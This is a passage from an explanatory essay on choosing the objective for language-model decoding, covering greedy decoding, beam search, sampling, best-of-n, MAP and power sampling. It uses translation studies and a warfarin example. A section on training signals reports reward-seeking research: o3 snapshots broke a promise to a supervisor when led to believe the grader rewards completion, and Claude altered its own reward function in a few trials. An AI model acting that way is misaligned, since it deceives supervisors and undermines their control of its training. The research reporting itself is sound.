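# Choosing the objective to optimise when a language model generates text

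## Why a search over possible outputs needs a stated objective

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to texts. Developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) so that the text which actually comes next gets a high probability. The unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt, the finished model produces a probability for every token that might follow. Add one of those tokens to the text, and it produces a fresh set of probabilities for the one after. Multiplying along a whole answer gives the probability of the answer:

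p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens. The product p(y|x) is the likelihood of y. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, including wrong and ungrammatical ones, and a separate rule has to select one of them as the output.

A decoding rule determines how text is produced from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened the distribution. Beam search keeps several partial outputs, extends each by every possible next token, and retains the few with the highest likelihood so far. Greedy decoding and beam search are both used to look for the mode, the single most probable output, but neither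 is guaranteed to find it, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

Decoding once takes little computation, and much research studies how using more could improve the output. Generation-time optimisation means using computation while a model is answering to find an output that scores highly on some criterion, without changing the model's weights. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods, and three of them show how the computation is used.

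Best-of-n draws n complete outputs from the model and returns the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a second model, such as a reward model or a verifier. A reward model predicts which of two outputs people would prefer and can score any single output, while a verifier assesses whether an output is correct. The computation required usually grows only in proportion to n, and the method works through a commercial interface that gives no access to the model's internals.

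Guided decoding acts earlier, while the text is being generated. The goal is to sample from a distribution proportional to p(y|x) × c(y), where c(y) scores a whole text, for example by a classifier's estimate that it is not toxic. Because the model generates one token at a time and c applies to finished texts, practical versions predict the finished text's score from the partial text and reweight the next-token probabilities accordingly.

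Tree search treats a partial answer like a position in a board game. The program generates several candidate next steps (lines of a proof, say), uses a value function to estimate how likely each partial answer is to end well, and directs further computation to the promising branches. The comparison with games has limits. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system, ran 1,600 simulations per move, which would take far too much computation with a large language model. Go also ends in a reliable win or loss from which a value function can learn, as Welleck and colleagues point out, but a paragraph of advice has no such result.

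Each of these methods leaves a function unspecified, whether it is called the score, the criterion or the value function. That function is the objective, which a search over outputs tries to maximise. The objective is distinct from the goal, which is what people actually want from the output, whether or not anyone has written it down. A measurable score that stands in for the goal is called a proxy.

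### Five answers to one question

A small example makes the blank visible. A user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is fine for a headache. Suppose that the model has only five possible answers, with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Content | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A stock refusal to give medical advice | 0.30 |
| B | "No", with the bleeding risk and paracetamol as the usual alternative | 0.18 |
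| C | A paraphrase of B | 0.16 |
| D | A longer B, with warning signs and when to seek help | 0.11 |
| E | A friendly and wrong "Yes" | 0.25 |

A best-of-n program that draws once from this model gets D 11% of the time and E 25% of the time. With four draws, the chance of getting at least one D rises to 37%, and the chance of at least one E rises to 68%. With sixteen draws, the figures are 85% and 99%. More computation makes the pool more likely to contain the fullest answer, D, but the dangerous one, E, becomes likely with fewer draws. The score determines which output the user sees. If the score is likelihood, the program returns A whenever A is in the pool. Under other objectives it returns a different one of the five, and under some it returns E.

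### The argument

The case for a stated objective is short enough to set out by premises.

1. A search that returns one output out of many needs a ranking of outputs.
2. The only ranking that comes with the model is likelihood.
3. Likelihood measures how expected a text is, which is a different thing from how good it is.
4. So the ranking must come from outside the model, or whoever builds the search must assume that likelihood tracks quality.

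A search needs a way to rank outputs, almost by definition. If a program samples sixteen answers and picks one at random, the user gets the same distribution of answers as from a single sample, but the program uses sixteen times as much computation.

The claim that the model supplies only likelihood is more open to dispute, because a developer can also ask the model to grade its own drafts, or can compare the drafts with one another and keep the most typical. But the developer still has to choose what to grade for or how to measure similarity, and that choice supplies an objective that the probabilities did not contain.

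The main reason is that the most probable output may not be a good one. A model could easily assign a high probability to the wrong "Yes" in the example, because most people who ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache can, and text on the subject reflects this. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a measurement from a single puzzle. An OpenAI model's greedy answer had a log-likelihood of −32.84, against −52.63 for the reference solution that the experimenters supplied. If these are natural logarithms, the model's answer was several hundred million times more probable than the reference. One puzzle is not enough to settle the question, and part of the gap may come from wording, since even a sound solution will look unexpected in someone else's phrasing. But that is itself a reason to distrust likelihood as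 a measure of quality, because unusual phrasing lowers it just as unusual content does.

Some methods assume that likelihood tracks quality. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) defines the quality of a chain of reasoning at each step by a "foresight probability" that comes from the model itself, then searches for the chain along which this probability rises fastest. The search is mathematically explicit, but whether the chains it favours are correct has to be tested for each model and task.

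### When likelihood and quality come apart

*Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) explains when likelihood fails to track the quality of an output. It uses "utility" to mean an output's quality on a given task, such as how well a translation conveys the message of the original or whether an answer is correct. An ideal system would return the output with the highest utility. Most utility functions that matter in practice are hard to optimise directly, so systems use likelihood as a proxy.

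A fictional language model, trained before Joe Biden became president of the United States, is asked for the shortest name of a US president. The correct answer was "John" before Biden's inauguration and is "Joe" after it. Greedy decoding returns "James" because "Ja" is the most probable first token. Beam search does better as a search and finds "John", the most probable complete answer. Both miss "Joe" because the model assigns it a very low likelihood.

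The output "James" is a search error, which more computation fixes. The error behind "John" is in the objective, since even a perfect search for the most likely output would return "John" every time.

Josifoski and colleagues trace such mismatches to three sources:

- Training imperfection: the data are finite, the fitting procedure is approximate, and the quantity that training optimises is not the true utility. Every model has some of this.
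- Distribution shift: the texts a model meets in use differ from those it learned from, as when developers pretrain a translation model on one collection and test it on another.
- Utility drift: the notion of a good output changes between development and use. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned to continue web text; someone who then wants only non-toxic continuations is applying a standard that its training never involved.

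The boundaries between these sources of mismatch are not sharp. Under the definitions, the president example is closer to utility drift, because the same question now has a different right answer, but it could also pass for distribution shift, since the world changed after the training data ended. The division is still useful because it indicates when likelihood might be an adequate objective. In the paper's tests, likelihood predicted utility well only where training imperfection was the sole source of mismatch. That is seldom the case for a general-purpose assistant, since its users have purposes that nobody listed during development.

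### Sampling and prompting without an objective

One objection is that people often get useful answers from language models without stating any objective. They type a question, and the system samples one reply.

Plain sampling does have an objective, though an implicit one. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, show this by changing what the decoder chooses. Instead of choosing a token, it first chooses a distribution q over tokens and then draws from q. Let s(v) be the model's score for token v. The decoder picks the q that maximises

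Σ q(v) s(v) − λ Ω(q)

The first term is the expected score, and the second is a penalty Ω on the shape of the distribution, weighted by λ. If λ is zero, all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, which is greedy decoding. If the penalty is negative entropy, Σ q(v) log q(v), it is larger when the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivative of the expected score minus the weighted penalty must equal the same constant for every token at the optimum. This makes q(v) proportional to exp(s(v)/λ), which is ordinary temperature sampling with temperature λ. For three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. At a temperature of 0.5, the top token's probability rises to about 0.88.

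If the score is the model's log-probability, log p(v), and λ is 1, the expression becomes the negative of the KL divergence from q to p, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. The expression is largest when q equals p, so plain sampling stays as close as possible to the model's distribution. Since training fitted that distribution to a body of text, the implicit aim is to imitate the text. In the warfarin case, a faithful imitation gives the wrong answer, "Yes", a quarter of the time.

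This result has two limits. With enough freedom in choosing the penalty, a great many rules can be derived as the solution to some optimisation problem, even if nobody had that problem in mind. The derivation also covers only one token at a time. Greedy decoding solves its problem exactly at every step and can still miss the most probable whole text, as the "James" example shows. The result still supports a more modest claim, that choosing plain sampling means choosing resemblance to the training text as the target.

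Prompting instead changes x, and with it the whole distribution p(y|x). If the user adds "answer as a careful pharmacist would", probability may move from the refusal and the wrong "Yes" towards B, C and D. Josifoski and colleagues class prompting as a way to align likelihood with utility before decoding begins, whereas a value function corrects the mismatch afterwards. Prompting is an alternative to search and often takes less compute, but it still requires a standard. Anyone who tries four prompts and keeps the best has judged the outputs by some criterion, even if they never stated it. Even with the best prompt, ten samples will usually differ, so a program that must return one of them still needs a way to rank them.

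The objection does limit where the argument applies. Welleck and colleagues acknowledge that models may become so good at some tasks that a single sample will almost certainly succeed. There would be no reason to search on those tasks, and so no need for a search objective.

### From what the user wants to what the search maximises

When the ranking comes from outside, it rarely comes directly from the user. Welleck and colleagues describe the steps between the user and the ranking, starting with "acceptability", A(S), a number for how well a set S of outputs serves the user. They score sets because a user may want several outputs at once, such as alternative solutions to a problem, and variety can make a set better. The acceptability scores, scaled to sum to one, form a target distribution, and the ideal generator is the one whose outputs come closest to that distribution on some measure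 of distance.

Nobody can build this ideal directly because, according to the survey, in practice we know neither how to measure acceptability to a user nor which notion of closeness the user would want. Designers therefore use a reward function r as a proxy for acceptability. Evaluating r for every candidate often takes too much computation, so they use a scoring function v as a proxy for r. Reward models, learned verifiers and the value functions of tree search are all examples of v.

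For the warfarin question, a reply might be acceptable if the user avoids a bleed and gets some relief from the headache. A workable r could be the grade a pharmacist would give the reply. A pharmacist can't grade sixteen drafts while the user waits, so v is a model that predicts that grade. Best-of-n picks the draft with the highest v, without checking the pharmacist's actual grade or what happens to the user. The result can go wrong because the grade leaves out something the user needed or because v predicts the grade incorrectly, and improving v fixes only the second problem.

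The formalism also allows objectives that do not maximise a score. One legitimate aim is to sample from the target distribution rather than return its most probable output. A novelist who asks for opening lines probably wants a varied set, while the user on warfarin wants one good answer.

### Training signals and generation-time scores

"Reward" is also used in training, in a sense that is easily confused with this one. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model trained this way does not necessarily pursue the score. In his example, a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the act, such as recognising trash and reaching for it, so training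 would probably produce a system that puts trash away but does not particularly seek button presses. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, and he sees no general reason to expect training to produce one. In 2023 he added a note restricting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

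A best-of-n program computes v for each candidate and returns the one with the highest score. It has no learned disposition that could diverge from v, so when v mistakenly scores an answer like E highest, the search returns E. An error in a training signal, by contrast, affects the user only through what the network happened to learn from it.

Researchers are now measuring how wide the gap is in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers further trained two copies of each snapshot on synthetic documents, with opposite claims for each copy about what the grader rewards, and then compared the copies' behaviour. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise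 to a supervisor. The copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents claiming that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% after training on documents claiming that it rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This weakens any blanket assurance that trained models ignore their graders, but it doesn't refute Turner. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and the method detects sensitivity to beliefs about the grader without distinguishing whether the model values approval as an end or as a means to something else. In his follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner had already rated direct reward optimisation as somewhat more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning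 begins. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously, and he cites an Anthropic experiment in which the company's Claude model altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Even a model that had fully learned its training objective might have learned the wrong one for search. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) distinguishes the two objectives. Standard training after the initial text-prediction stage maximises the expected reward of one response, E[r(x, y)]. Best-of-k, which is best-of-n with k draws, depends on the expected reward of the best response in the set, E[max r(x, yᵢ)]. Suppose that one model always earns a reward of 0.6, while another earns 1 on 30% of its tries and 0 on the rest. For a single response, the first model has the higher expected reward, 0.6 compared with 0.3. With five draws and a score that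 recognises the successes, the second model averages 0.83, while the first still averages 0.6.

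## The model's own probability as the objective

The simplest choice of objective is the number that the model already supplies. Maximum a posteriori decoding, or MAP decoding, returns the output with the highest likelihood:

y* = argmax p(y|x)

Argmax means "the y that makes the expression largest", so y* is the mode. In the warfarin example, the mode is A, the stock refusal, which has probability 0.30. A better search would not help this user, because even a perfect search returns A every time.

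Checking every possible output is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ texts of twenty tokens. The usual approximations are greedy decoding and beam search. The number of partial outputs that beam search keeps is called the beam size. A larger beam generally gets closer to the mode but takes more computation. If likelihood were a good objective, larger beams should produce better text.

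### The empty translation

A model can end its text at any point, because the end of the text is a token with its own probability. Suppose that a good translation takes twenty tokens and that the model gives each one a probability of 0.8, given the tokens before it. The likelihood of the whole translation is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. Suppose also that the model gives a probability of 0.02 to stopping at once. The likelihood of the empty output is then 0.02, which is higher than the translation's because it has only one factor. A perfect search would therefore return the empty output, unless some other very short text were even more likely. Greedy decoding happens to avoid this problem because it compares only the probabilities of the next token, and at the first step 0.8 is higher than 0.02.

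In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, a study of neural machine translation (NMT), Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) computed the mode exactly and showed that this happens in practice. Their program first runs beam search and records the likelihood of the result. It then explores the possible translations branch by branch, abandoning any branch whose likelihood drops below that of the best complete translation found so far. Abandoning these branches is safe because each further token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so a partial translation can only become less likely as it grows. When no branches remain, the best translation found is the mode. The method is too slow for everyday use but good enough for analysis.

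They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German with a Transformer, the type of neural network that current language models are also built on. The table below gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference.

| Search | BLEU | Length ratio | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
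| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search got the best BLEU score even though it missed the most probable translation most of the time. Increasing the beam size from 10 to 100 made the search ten times slower, and it still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. The larger beam also produced worse translations because they were too short.

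Stahlberg and Byrne then tested how much of the problem was length. When they required a translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source, many of the modes were still only a third to a half as long as the source, so the search still favoured short outputs. When they fixed the length to that of the human reference, exact search scored 37.9 against 37.0 for beam search. That comparison covers only the 48% of sentences for which the slower constrained search finished in time, and a working system would not know the reference length. Still, it suggests that likelihood ranks translations of equal length fairly well but compares long ones with short ones poorly. The usual fix is to divide the log-likelihood by the length. This removes the collapse, but exact search then scored 36.4, slightly below ordinary beam search.

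### Repetition, and the point where quality turns

In open-ended writing, maximising probability causes problems besides length. Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that GPT-2 degenerates under beam search, typically by repeating phrases. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives a mechanism for greedy decoding, in which picking a highly probable token makes the same choice even more probable the next time, until the text falls into a loop. Because greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, it can't leave the loop by chance as sampling can.

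*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) reports that Zhang and colleagues removed the effect of length by comparing likelihood with human ratings for texts of one fixed length. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and fell beyond it. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) reproduced the pattern in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. This pattern explains why people can disagree about whether higher likelihood makes text better and all have supporting data. Raising likelihood a little above that of random samples improves the text, but raising it much further makes the text worse.

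### Competing explanations

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, arguing that a translation model has failed to learn that a translation must carry over the content of the source if it gives its highest probability to an empty output. A larger, highly tuned Transformer ranked the empty output highest for 25.8% of sentences, about half the rate of the standard one, which gives their view some support. Earlier work they cite traces the flaw to training. The model has to set each token's probability before the rest of the text exists, and it has difficulty estimating how much probability all the longer continuations will need.

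Eikema and Aziz blamed the decision to look for the mode. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions, and drew random samples from them. On sentences held out from training, the samples resembled human translations fairly closely in length, vocabulary and word order. Beam search outputs were usually shorter and fitted the data less well. The models also spread probability very thinly across possible translations. On average, 1,000 samples per sentence covered between 16% and 58% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. The most probable output may therefore hold a tiny share of the probability, and a defect in it is weak evidence about the other outputs. In the toy example above, for instance, the model would produce an empty translation only 2% of the time. Eikema and Aziz recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding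 instead, which picks the output most similar to the others the model might give.

This explains why the mode is bad but not why beam search works well, since beam search is itself an attempt to find the mode. Meister, Cotterell and Vieira proposed in 2020 that beam search does well because it in effect maximises a different objective, log p(y|x) − λR(y), where the penalty R grows when information is spread unevenly over the text. The information content of a token is its negative log-probability, so an improbable token carries a lot. In the toy example, stopping at once carries 3.9 units of information (in natural logarithms), all in one token. The translation carries 4.5 units in total, or 0.22 per token. The empty output has the lower total, so maximising likelihood selects it. Beam search discards any partial text with a very improbable token early on, even if every later token would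 have been probable, so it ends up with the translation, whose information is evenly spread.

Meister and colleagues later hypothesised that readers expect a whole text to carry about as much information as the average text of its kind. That average is the entropy of the distribution. Readers find a text dull if it carries far less information and hard to follow if it carries far more. To test this, they collected ratings of stories and news summaries, with five annotators for each of 200 texts per decoding method and task. Highly rated texts fell within one standard deviation of the model's entropy more often than random samples did, and the worst-rated texts tended to carry much less information than the entropy. They call their evidence preliminary, and the hypothesis has an obvious gap as an objective, because a false statement can carry exactly the expected amount of information. In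 the warfarin example, the entropy is 1.552. The closest answer is B, the correct "No", at 1.715, but this is luck, because E, the dangerous "Yes", at 1.386, is only 0.004 further away.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a perfect model would have the same problem. Suppose that an input has N equally good outputs and that a small fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead, such as an empty line or a copy of the input. A perfectly trained model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. The mode is good only if

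ε < 10 / (10 + N)

For a short sentence with 20 acceptable translations, up to a third of the data can be rubbish before the mode, the single most probable output, goes bad. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which one could write in perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ ways, the limit is a fraction of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, and no collection of text is that clean. A bad output becomes the mode because there are so few bad outputs, while the good ones split their much larger share of the probability among an enormous number of wordings.

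If this explanation is right, longer inputs should have empty modes more often, even if the model gives the empty output no more probability than before, because the number of good outputs grows so fast. A simple preference for short texts would not predict this. Yoshida and colleagues found that as sentences got longer in a Chinese–English translation model, the probability of an empty output fell but the share of empty modes rose. They also made exact search work on language models with 7 billion parameters. The mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts with Meta's LLaMA, which at that stage had only learned to continue text. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on examples that always contained a full reply. Some of the other modes were bad in different ways. LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output"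 for 46 of 1,000 prompts.

If good text ranks just below the bad outputs in probability, excluding those outputs should be enough to find it. Yoshida and colleagues therefore searched for the most probable output of a given length, in the translation model and in a GPT-2 fine-tuned to write stories. When the length allowed a complete sentence, nearly all of these outputs were fluent and relevant. Exact search at a fixed length takes so much computation that they stopped at 12 tokens, and outputs that short are weak evidence about a page of text. For longer outputs they used an approximate search guided by a classifier, and people judged its results better than those of ordinary beam search.

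The four explanations are compatible, and each has some evidence behind it. Better models have fewer empty modes, fine-tuning on clean data removes most of them, and random samples from all these models look reasonable. MAP decoding can be made to work, but I would not conclude from this that likelihood is a complete objective. The search for a conditional mode maximises p(y|x, A(y) = a), where A is an attribute such as length or "complete answer". By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(y|x) multiplied by the probability that y has the attribute. Someone has to choose that attribute, so part of the objective comes from outside the model.

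### Sampling as imitation

Sampling produces each output with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, rather than trying to find the best output. The decoder draws the first token from the model's distribution, the second from its distribution given the first, and so on. The probability of drawing a whole text is the product of these probabilities, which is p(y|x). Aboulalaâ contrasts this with greedy decoding, where taking the best token at each step fails to give the best text. If a continuation is right in 45% of contexts like the current one, a faithful imitator writes it 45% of the time.

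In the warfarin example, a sampler gives one of the three correct answers (B, C or D) 45% of the time. That is sensible if the aim is to reproduce the mixture of things that people write. But it would be unacceptable for a pharmacist to answer the same question differently on different days, in proportion to how often each answer is heard.

Random sampling almost never produces the mode, or single most probable output, when the text is long, because nearly all samples fall in the typical set, the outputs whose information content is close to the entropy. In an example adapted from Yoshida and colleagues, each word of a 100-word story independently has a one in ten chance of being misspelt, with one possible misspelling per word. The most probable version has no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong, but a sampler produces it only about once in 38,000 draws. Any particular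 version with ten errors is 3.5 billion times less probable than the error-free one, but there are about 17 trillion such versions. As a result, about 94% of draws contain between five and fifteen errors.

In this story the mode is better than the typical text, while in translation the mode was empty and the typical text was fine, so a text can be the mode or be typical without being good. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that noise can ruin the mode when a few bad outputs recur often, and can ruin samples when it consists of a vast variety of small errors. The theory of typical sets also fits language models only loosely. Meister and colleagues note that its guarantees require a process whose statistics stay stable over time, and a language model that eventually ends its text does not meet this requirement.

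Small errors are the practical problem with plain sampling. A model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, and Aboulalaâ supposes that 3% of it at each step goes to implausible tokens. Over 500 tokens, the chance of never drawing one is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about one in four million. After drawing one, the model has to continue as if it were part of a sensible text. Practical systems therefore reshape each next-token distribution before drawing from it. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the leading tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-p has the advantage that its set shrinks when one continuation is nearly certain and grows when many are plausible.

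### One optimisation problem behind the common samplers

Ji and colleagues derive all these adjustments from the formulation described earlier, in which the decoder chooses the next-token distribution q that maximises expected score minus a weighted penalty. The full problem also constrains which distributions the decoder may choose. Top-k sampling keeps the entropy penalty of temperature sampling and adds the constraint that q(v) is zero for every token outside the k most probable. Top-p sampling uses the same penalty but restricts q to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p.

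In the earlier example, three tokens have scores of 3, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035 at a temperature of 1. Top-k with k = 2 removes the third token and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p with p = 0.9 gives the same result, because the first token's probability is below 0.9 and the first two add up to more than 0.9. With p = 0.7, only the first token remains, so decoding is greedy at this step.

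Entropy penalties never reduce a probability to exactly zero. The slope of q log q becomes infinitely steep as q approaches zero, so the optimum always leaves every allowed token a little probability, and a hard cut has to come from the constraint. A penalty of ½ Σ q(v)² has no such barrier. Its solution is

q(v) = max(0, s(v) − η) / λ

where s(v) is the token's score, λ is the weight of the penalty, and η is whatever threshold makes the probabilities add up to one. With λ = 2 the three tokens get 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The cut now follows from the penalty, and nobody has to set k or p.

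Ji and colleagues also use the framework to design a decoder for systems that draw several samples. They call it Best-of-K, although it changes the sampling distribution rather than choosing among finished outputs. Its objective includes 1 − (1 − q(v))ᴷ, the chance that token v appears at least once in K draws, and a penalty for moving away from the model's distribution. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the decoder raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 53.0% to 71.6% at a temperature of 0.9. A follow-up paper, *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), turns the approach into a software library that lets developers add several penalties together with chosen weights.

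The framework describes precisely how these decoders differ, but it gives no reason to think that the score s(v) measures quality, since in all of them s(v) comes from the model's own next-token probabilities. It also works one token at a time.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

Researchers have recently brought likelihood back as an objective for reasoning problems. Developers usually improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some researchers suspect that this training mostly concentrates probability on solutions that the original model, the base model, already found likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same effect without any training. They sample from what they call the power distribution:

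p_α(y|x) = p(y|x)^α / Σ p(y′|x)^α

The sum runs over all possible outputs. Setting α = 1 gives plain sampling, and as α grows, the probability concentrates on the mode. Values in between favour likely texts without always selecting the most likely one.

This differs from sampling at a temperature of 1/α, although many people assume the two are the same. Temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, without accounting for where the token leads. Karan and Du illustrate the difference with a toy example whose printed probabilities add up to only 0.90, so the figures here are adjusted. Suppose that a text begins with a or b. Only one continuation can follow a, and the complete text has a probability of 0.44. Two continuations can follow b, and each complete text has a probability of 0.28. Let α be 2.

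| | Text beginning with a | Each text beginning with b |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 44% | 28% |
| Temperature ½ | 38% | 31% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 55% | 22% |

At the first step, b has a total probability of 0.56, so low temperature favours b and makes the most probable complete text, which starts with a, less likely than under plain sampling. The power distribution squares the probabilities of complete texts before adding them, which gives 0.44² = 0.194 for a and 2 × 0.28² = 0.157 for b, so it favours a. Karan and Du think this helps with reasoning, where an attractive early step can lead to many mediocre continuations and a less obvious one to a single good solution.

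Nobody can compute the sum over all outputs, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. The program starts with a draft, picks a random position, and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It accepts the new version if its p^α is high enough compared with the old one's, after correcting for how easily the model would propose each version from the other. Otherwise it accepts the new version only with a certain probability. If these steps were repeated forever, the drafts would follow the power distribution. Karan and Du build the text in blocks of 192 tokens with ten rewrites per block, at α = 4. They estimate that this generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

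Their results on MATH500, in percent correct, compare the method with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method:

| Model | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

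The method comes within four points of reinforcement learning on the two Qwen models, which is impressive given that it uses no training and no checker of answers. However, most of its gain over plain sampling can be achieved with less computation. Low temperature alone gives 19 of the 25 points for the first model, with almost no extra computation, and gets close to the 71.6% that Best-of-K reached with the same model in a different set-up. The method's largest advantage over reinforcement learning, 60 points for Phi-3.5 on the programming benchmark HumanEval, arose in large part because GRPO training had lowered that model's score.

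Karan and Du found that accuracy on MATH500 was highest at α = 4 and roughly stable from α = 2 upwards, and they expect that maximising likelihood outright would do worse. The same setting of α = 4 makes an unhelpful answer more likely in the warfarin question, where the likeliest text is a refusal. Raising the five probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them increases the refusal's probability from 30% to 58% and that of the dangerous "Yes" from 25% to 28%. Correct advice falls from 45% to 13% because its probability was split among three wordings, each of which becomes less likely relative to the refusal.

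### Does the power distribution deserve the credit?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these programs sample from the power distribution. Rewriting a block of text typically changes its log-likelihood by tens of units, and once that difference is multiplied by α, a rewrite that lowers the likelihood has almost no chance of being accepted. In their diagnostic runs at high α, the Metropolis–Hastings program accepted almost no such rewrites, and then got stuck.

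Power-SMC, a faster successor that develops many drafts in parallel and copies the promising ones, failed in a similar way. In a run with 64 drafts, the weight was concentrated on about eight of them within 64 tokens, and by the end all the drafts descended from six distinct beginnings. A program in that state is searching for high likelihood, and the exact value of α hardly affects it.

If so, a plain search should do equally well. Talwar and colleagues ran 16 low-temperature samples in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four with the highest likelihood and duplicated them. They also built a faithful version of the power distribution, by fine-tuning a model until its ordinary samples followed the distribution closely. (This is possible because the power distribution is a special case of reward maximisation, with log-likelihood as the reward.) The accuracies on MATH500 were:

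| Model | Low temperature | Power-SMC | Best-of-n with resampling | Fine-tuned to the power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63.1 | 70.6 | 70.0 | no usable result |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 41.7 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 43.6 |

The simple search reproduces nearly all of the gain. The faithful version is the best method for one model, does worse than the cruder methods for another, and fails for the third. Fine-tuning the base model towards the power distribution produced degenerate, overly short outputs, because short texts have higher likelihoods. Stahlberg and Byrne found the same problem seven years earlier in a different kind of model. The approximate samplers avoid it only because they don't reach their target, as was the case with beam search in translation.

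The critique has weaknesses. Its accuracy comparison includes Power-SMC but not Karan and Du's original program, so the case against that program rests on the diagnostic runs. The experiments use only two benchmarks and small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters. On the second benchmark, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the paper's discussion ranks best-of-n above the faithful version, but its results put the faithful version ahead on both models where it worked, by 41.0% to 36.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That sizeable gain is a reason not to dismiss the power distribution entirely. Talwar and colleagues also found that mild sharpening, at α = 1.5, increased the chance that at least one of many samples was correct. Still, their central claim seems sound to me, that the reported gains come mainly from selecting likely texts and do not show that the power distribution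 is the right target.

### When likelihood is good enough

Josifoski and colleagues found that likelihood predicts quality well only when a model is used on text like its training data and its users want outputs like those in the training examples. A translation system tested on the kind of documents it was trained on nearly meets both conditions.

The experiments on modes suggest that the number of acceptable answers also matters. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer, while the empty modes of Alpaca and Guanaco generally came from open-ended requests. When only a few wordings are acceptable, each can be probable enough to beat degenerate outputs. Fixing the length has a similar effect because it rules out very short outputs, the easiest way to score well. Mathematics only partly fits this pattern. A problem has one final answer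 but many routes to it, which may be why a moderate push towards likelihood helps there, while faithful maximisation can collapse.

A developer who meets these conditions can reasonably use beam search or a low temperature and avoid the work of creating a separate score. The warfarin question meets neither condition, since most text about ibuprofen is not meant for people on warfarin and good advice can take many forms. Correct answers together hold 45% of the probability, against 30% for the refusal, but likelihood measures each wording separately rather than their total.

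## Agreement among the model's own answers

Minimum Bayes risk decoding (MBR decoding) lets similar answers support one another, so different wordings of the same advice no longer compete separately. It returns the output with the highest expected utility when the model itself supplies the answers for comparison:

y* = argmax Σ p(y′|x) u(y, y′)

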